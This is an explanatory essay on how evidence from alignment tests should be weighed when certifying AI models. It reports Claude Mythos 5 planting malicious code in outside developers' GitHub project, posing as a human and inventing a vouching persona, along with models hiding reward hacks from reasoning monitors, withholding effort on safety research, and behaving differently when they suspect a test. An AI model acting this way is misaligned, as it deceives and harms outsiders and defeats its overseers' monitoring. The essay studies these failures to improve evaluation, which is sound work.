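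A fail can be strong evidence of misalignment, depending on how often a sound model would fail for innocent reasons. Suppose a misaligned model would fail 30% of tests. If a sound model would fail one test in 1,000 by misreading its instructions, the likelihood ratio is 300, and a fail raises the probability of misalignment from 0.1% to 23%. If a sound model would fail 5% of tests because it took the scenario for a game, the ratio is only 6, and the probability rises to just 0.6%. Investigating a fail therefore mostly means checking for innocent explanations.

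### The Mythos 5 incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and committed misconduct that affected real people and organisations.

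Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the run that Anthropic examined most closely. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the exercise was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and decided to put malicious code in a project there, expecting the machine to download it.

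The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 submitted the code and emailed them while posing as a human user. After an outsider warned them that the code was malicious, the model invented another person to vouch for the code. The developers never accepted the change, and the run ended only when the model used up its text allowance. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

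Mythos 5 may have acted innocently, believing that the developers were characters in the exercise. It had called them "personas", and its assigned task was to attack things. In August the institute was still unsure how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Replaying the same moment

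After a model fails, evaluators can give a fresh instance the same text and see whether it fails again. This is close to sending an employee back to the morning of her offence to see whether she would repeat it, which an agency can't do.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the institute's replays. On long tasks, software periodically has a model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and used a simulator with no internet access in place of the outside world. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification,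 or 225 for each model they tested.

If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, the clarifications should have made attacks less frequent. Mythos 5 continued attacking in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers stopped the replay at the same point and asked the model directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When they also added a section to the summary saying not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

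Repeated runs let us estimate how often a model fails, though not always precisely. From the 25 out of 25, we can be 95% confident that Mythos 5 would continue at least 86% of the time from that point. The 3 out of 25 is consistent with any rate from about 3% to 31%. "Attacking" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

The replays are also evidence about whether the mistake was honest. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date, 2026, was a sign of a fake world, although that was the actual year. The researchers saw no clearly bad arguments that the developer was real. Someone who is merely careless should sometimes err in the inconvenient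 direction too, so I find it hard to explain this pattern as an honest mistake. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning", but they lack the information about training needed to confirm the cause.

Bot Mutiny also reports results from Anthropic's own replays. From early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when Anthropic inserted a remark into its earlier reasoning that real people could get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" is at work, which would also fit the institute's results, since the institute's replays began when the attack was already planned.

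Every replay starts from a point in a run that investigators chose because it had gone badly, so none of these percentages measures how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary work. If one run in 40 reached such a point and 83% of those went on to an attack, the rate per run would be about 2%. More replays from the same point would estimate the attack rate there more precisely, but would provide almost no information about any other point.

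### Was it only one bad transcript?

The institute wrote 100 simulated scenarios to find out how widespread the behaviour was. In each one, a model had to complete a hacking exercise and could attack outsiders to get ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through each scenario two to five times and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

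| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
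| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 60% is strong evidence that the incident came from a broad tendency of the weights rather than being a freak result. The bottom two rows are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack seemed impractical, so it might attack if one were easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons but showed much more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three quarters of its runs hit the text limit before they were due to end.

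According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped the newer Claude models, while the institute can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised an evaluation. The scenarios can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict a low score.

### Innocent explanations

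A model that plays a villain because a user asked for a story has done what the user wanted. If a grader overlooks the request and counts the villain's lines as a failure, the result is a false alarm. Evaluators can usually check for this by removing the fictional framing and running the task again.

Failures under ambiguous instructions are harder to interpret, because the evaluator may be at fault. XenoSpectrum reports that ten of Mythos 5's runs had the faulty instructions that prohibited the intended route, and that the model tried to attack that route anyway in seven of them. This could show disregard for an explicit limit, or a reasonable guess that the instructions contained a mistake, which they did, so I would put little weight on those seven attempts on their own. The faulty instructions don't excuse the attack on outside developers in the same way, because no reading of them made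 those developers a target. But they made the exercise nearly impossible to complete by permitted means, which may have made such an attack more likely.

A model may also misbehave because it suspects a test and thinks nothing in it is real. In the institute's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% misbehaviour rate may therefore overstate how often it would misbehave towards real people. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower rate in the same scenarios, at 7%, but OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. That test examined whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

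The scenarios differed, so both results may be accurate, but a certifier who saw only one of them would be misled. A model's awareness that it is being tested makes it harder to choose between them. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this undermined its tests of Astra.

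Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. One reason is that models sometimes believe this when it is false, as Mythos 5 apparently did. They cite an OpenAI figure that such beliefs appear in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Suppose a model would attack outsiders only when it thought they were fictional. At that rate, it would lack this restraint in about 76 of every 10,000 real tasks. Few of those tasks would give it any reason to attack, but the belief that seemed to excuse its misconduct in the test would still be a hazard in real use.

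A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make it fail more or less often, and evaluators rarely know which. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Without that information, nobody can tell whether to adjust the model's failure rate up or down.

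### False alarms among millions of transcripts

A developer that searches the records of many runs has a population again, so the lesson from screening people applies directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

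The first scan flagged 2.3 million transcripts for every incident. It was never meant to identify misconduct, so this ratio doesn't make it a bad test, but anyone who treated a flag as an accusation would have been wrong almost every time.

An innocent transcript needs no further action, but a single confirmed break-in is evidence about every instance of the model responsible, because they all share the same weights. A search can therefore change the assessment of the whole model even if almost every transcript it covers is innocent.

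Such searches can also miss real cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own analysis, its monitor would probably have missed one of the other incidents involving Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. A reviewer who accepts a model's stated excuse dismisses real incidents along with false alarms.

### A gap that no single run reveals

In the Mythos 5 incident, anyone who read the transcript could see what had gone wrong. A model that quietly did worse work on certain subjects would be much harder to detect. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator gives a model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing, without disclosing that it is holding back.

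One unfinished safety item is almost no evidence that a model is holding back. A model that holds back would leave 90% of the safety items unfinished, and one that doesn't would leave 84%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.84, or 1.07. If the probability that the model is holding back was 10% before the test, one unfinished item would raise it to 10.6%.

An evaluator needs many items to detect the gap. With 500 items under each framing, the model would complete on average about 50 under one and 80 under the other. The difference of 30 is nearly three times its standard error of about 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 490 items under each framing, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. An employer could hardly get such evidence about one employee, who would remember the earlier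 tasks and notice the pattern.

Matching the tasks deals with the most obvious innocent explanation, that safety research is harder. The evaluator could check the matching by giving the same tasks to an older model. If the older model showed no gap, the tasks would be a less likely cause. A monitor that judges one transcript at a time would probably miss the behaviour, because an ordinary failed attempt at a hard problem looks much the same.

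A model with ethical doubts about a task could refuse it openly instead of passing off poor work as a real attempt. The earlier study by Souly and colleagues found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, but it found no confirmed sabotage. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the researcher knows that the work isn't done. Concealed poor work would be a worse failure because it could lead a developer to conclude that a safeguard doesn't work when nobody has properly tried it.

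### When one instance's failure counts against every copy

When one instance of a model misbehaves, the failure should count against every copy, because they all run the same weights. An agency that catches one spy among 10,000 employees, by contrast, doesn't suspend the rest. A model's failure should not count against the other copies if investigators can trace it to something those copies will never have, such as a customer's fine-tuning, a corrupted memory file or a user's request that it play a villain. A tool that only one instance had is a weaker excuse, because the developer may later give it to the others.

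Replays can separate these causes if investigators change one thing at a time. If fresh instances misbehave only with the original memory file, the weights respond badly to that file, and the next step is to find out how easily another instance could end up with a similar one. If the behaviour never returns, chance may have played a large part, but that doesn't show the weights are safe. A tendency to attack someone once in 10,000 tasks would probably not reappear in 225 replays, but it would still produce about 100 attacks in a million similar tasks.

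The failure can count against every copy of the model even though some uses are more dangerous than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted customers who need fewer restrictions. A failure by one is evidence about the disposition of both. But if Fable's safeguards would stop nine tenths of the harm, L might be 50 times B for Fable and 500 times B for Mythos, so the thresholds for withholding them would be about 2% and 0.2%. At a posterior of 0.5%, the developer could release Fable and withhold Mythos. Anthropic says its safeguards for the earlier Fable 5 would have flagged the attack on the GitHub project immediately.

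The threshold also assumes that a misaligned model does more harm than good. That is sensible for a serious hidden fault, but a developer may know of a fault that matters only in some kinds of work. If a model withheld effort only on safety research, a customer who wanted billing software repaired would lose little, but a laboratory that relied on the model to test its safeguards could lose a great deal. The laboratory would have good reason not to use the model for that work, even if it were willing to sell it to everyone else.

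## What if a failed model is retrained and tested again?

When a model fails, its developer can rarely afford to start again from nothing, so it usually trains the failed model further and repeats the test. Eventually some version will probably pass. The strength of that pass as evidence depends on whether the retraining removed the fault or only taught the model to pass the test.

### Starting again with a new model

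In the simplest case, the developer behaves like the employer. It discards every model that fails, trains a new one from scratch and stops at the first pass. Suppose each new model independently has a 5% chance of being misaligned, misaligned models pass the test 20% of the time, and good models pass 90% of the time. Of 1,000 models, 50 are misaligned and 10 of those pass. Of the 950 good ones, 855 pass. A model that passes has a 10 in 865 chance of being misaligned, or about 1.2%.

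The number of earlier failures makes no difference. If F is the probability that a model fails, then

chance of k failures, then a misaligned model that passes = F^k × 0.05 × 0.2

chance of k failures, then a good model that passes = F^k × 0.95 × 0.9

The F^k cancels when we compare the two, so a developer whose tenth model passes is in the same position as one whose first model passes.

This result holds only if the developer knows that 5% of the models it trains are misaligned, and no developer knows how often its training goes wrong. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the training method is flawed and half of its models are misaligned, and a 90% chance that it is sound and none are. The average is still 5%. But models from a flawed method fail the test 45% of the time, compared with 10% for models from a sound one, so each failure multiplies the odds that the method is flawed by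 4.5.

| Failures so far | Chance that the method is flawed | Next model misaligned, before its test | Next model misaligned, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 69% | 35% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 16% |

After two failures, a third model that passes is twice as likely to be misaligned as the first model was before anyone tested it.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, an essay on how developers should use alignment tests, argues that real attempts are related in this way. The same people, or people who talk to each other, come up with all the training ideas, and successive runs may differ only in a few settings. Each failure should therefore lower a developer's confidence in its methods in general.

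### Choosing with a test and training against it

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, compares two ways of using a test for misalignment. In the example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the model with a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%. The example assumes that a small change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass the test while leaving it misaligned, and training will probably find that change.

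MacDermott also gives an everyday version. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first who can does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing which sentence he will ask about, so the next passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

In the 5% example, suppose the developer trains against the test from the start, and every model learns to pass but its disposition doesn't change. All 1,000 models pass, including the 50 that are misaligned, so a pass leaves the probability of misalignment at 5%.

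A model that has already failed is much more likely to be misaligned. Of the 1,000 models, 135 fail the first time, and 40 of those are misaligned. If the developer then trains these 135 until they pass, and the training changes nothing else, the chance that one of them is misaligned is 40 in 135, or 30%. A customer who knows about the first failure should use that figure, while one who knows only that the model eventually passed should put the chance at 5%, the average over models that passed at once and models that needed retraining. A certificate that leaves out the failures therefore omits some of the most useful evidence.

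Retraining that fixes misalignment would reduce the 30% share of misaligned models. If it cured three quarters of them, 10 would remain among the 135, or 7%. For a retrained model to be as safe as one that passed the first time, retraining would have to cure about 96% of the misaligned models without making any of the good ones misaligned.

Retraining may also change very little, in which case the model may pass the second test by luck. Both results then count as evidence about the same disposition. The fail multiplies the odds of misalignment by 8 and the pass multiplies them by 0.22, so the probability of misalignment is 8.6% if the test's errors are independent.

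### The case for training against a test

The essay on alignment proxies replies to MacDermott that training can change both factors in Bayes' theorem:

odds after a pass = prior odds under this training × likelihood ratio under this training

Training against a test usually makes a pass less informative, but it may also make misalignment less common. In the 5% example, using the test only to select models lowers the probability that a passing model is misaligned to 1.2%. If training against the test made its results uninformative but cut the prior to 1%, the developer would still end up slightly better off.

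According to the essay, retraining is most likely to correct a model's values early in training, when the model is too weak to fake a pass and its values may not yet be settled. Later, the same pressure may only teach it to fake. The essay compares this with tests of character that work on children and fail on adults.

Some tests do harm at any stage. Suppose a developer rewards a model for admitting few mistakes. A misaligned model that never admits anything will outscore a mostly aligned model that admits its small faults, so selecting for a high score would be worse than picking a model at random.

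MacDermott calls training against a misalignment detector "doomed", but others are more hopeful. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it, and suggests that the fairly good alignment of current models may be evidence of this. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* accepts that developers might train against their detectors, and expects this to be more useful the more robust the detector is. MacDermott's conclusion holds if a tiny change in the weights can defeat the test, but experiments are needed to find out whether real tests are like that.

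### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models at Anthropic in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material and repeated the test.

| Added training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
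|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

(A token is a word or piece of a word.)

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Suppose a certifier used 20 of these dilemmas and failed any model that lapsed once. The original model would fail 99% of the time, and a model with a 1% lapse rate only 18% of the time. Yet the second model would be hardly better aligned, as measured by the audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

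The training on advice carried over to the test, even though the training conversations looked quite different, with the user facing the dilemma and the model only discussing it. The model trained on them matched the best test score with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it did better in the audits too. Kutasov and colleagues think it learned why some actions are better than others, and that copying good behaviour taught it less. When they left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate in the test was 19% instead of 1%.

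A certifier who saw only the test results could not distinguish the two models that scored 1%. The certifier would also need the audits or a record of what the developer trained on.

Anthropic has seen the same thing in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differed in many other ways. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about whether the better methods keep working as models grow.

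### Google's accidental penalty

Developers often have a second program read a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effects of penalising those signs in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty reached the model's reasoning by accident.

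According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

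A developer who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would also have become less sensitive, catching 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end. That drop goes only part of the way to the point where misaligned models pass as often as good ones, but it happened in a single small run, and nobody was trying to produce it.

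Such damage may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three model organisms whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because it was trained against a monitor. They added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, and monitoring improved in all three. Because this stage doesn't use a monitor, the monitor can still be used as a test.

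### Keeping some tests out of training

The usual remedy is to hold some tests out of training and use them only to judge the result. This worked in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, where the audits still detected a problem after the dilemmas no longer did.

However, a held-out test becomes less informative with repeated use, because developers keep changing the model until it passes. Suppose a misaligned model keeps its disposition through a series of small changes, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing. Within ten attempts, 89% of such models would pass, and a good model would almost certainly pass too. Someone who knows only that a version passed within ten attempts should therefore lower a 5% prior for misalignment only to 4.5%. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a held-out test, but says the problem is much smaller in practice than with training.

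Knowing how many versions failed would restore much of the lost evidence. A developer could also set a maximum number of attempts in advance, or save one test for the final version and use it only once. These measures will matter more as attempts become easier. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that look for training fixes to ten alignment failures, and Anthropic has released the software so that other developers can do the same. The paper acknowledges that its evaluations are only stand-ins for misalignment in real use.

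Held-out tests can also leak into training indirectly. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose first stage of training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have encountered it in training, but newer models may have. Anthropic also reported in its April update that it uses its monitoring tools to watch reinforcement learning and to filter fine-tuning examples. A model trained only on examples a monitor has approved may tend to pass that monitor's checks, though filtering probably puts less pressure on a model than a direct penalty does.

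A held-out test also helps little if it shares the weaknesses of the tests used in training. Developers could measure this overlap by training model organisms against one detection method and checking how much worse the other methods perform.

A developer that keeps a good test out of training gives up whatever the model would have learned from it. The essay on alignment proxies suggests using the best tests on trial runs to find out which training method works best, then applying that method in full to the model that matters. This is better than drawing models at random until one passes, but only a developer that can afford several runs can do it.

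### When should a certificate lapse?

Developers also change models that have passed. Suppose a certified model has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned, a new one would have 5%, and a change has probability c of making the old test results irrelevant. The chance of misalignment after the change is then

(1 − c) × 1.2% + c × 5%

If the developer's threshold for withholding a model is 2%, the certificate remains valid as long as c is below about 22%. Above that, the developer needs to test again. This rule is lenient because the 5% may be too low if the change itself encourages misconduct.

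Fine-tuning should normally void a certificate. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. In another experiment, fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating that required the model to evade oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the cheating spread. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* also reports that fine-tuning on example answers strongly influences how safely Google's models behave.

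Good dispositions can survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of teaching a model about its constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless. In its work with automated researchers, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks, so a developer that adds a round of training in programming, for example, can't assume that they will. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and such measurements might eventually let developers estimate c instead of guessing it.

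Giving a model new tools can also void its certificate, because passing a test in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it can, for example, send email. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough when models were mostly used for chat. Kutasov and colleagues now think the lack of tools in training was largely responsible for the blackmail, which appeared when the models could act by themselves. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training helped, even though the models never needed to use them.

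Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies often give a model their own brand name and personality, so a certifier should test the model under several names or certify it only for the names tested.

Memory is harder to handle because it changes a little every day. Anthropic's model organism that damaged code only after several sessions would have passed any test that used a fresh memory file. Voiding the certificate whenever a file grows would be impractical. A developer could instead test the model with memory files as long as it expects users' files to become, and retest before allowing longer ones.

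A certificate may also depend on how well the developer can monitor the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two signs that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide: how well models solve problems without it, and how well they can control what they write. Some design changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI considers both signs imperfect, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. A test that relies on written reasoning may therefore be less sensitive for a new version than for the old one, even if nobody has trained the model against that test.

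Sometimes evaluators learn something new about a model whose weights have not changed. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring this control did not yet exist. Any certificate that assumed the model could not disguise its reasoning would have needed review once the benchmark results came in.
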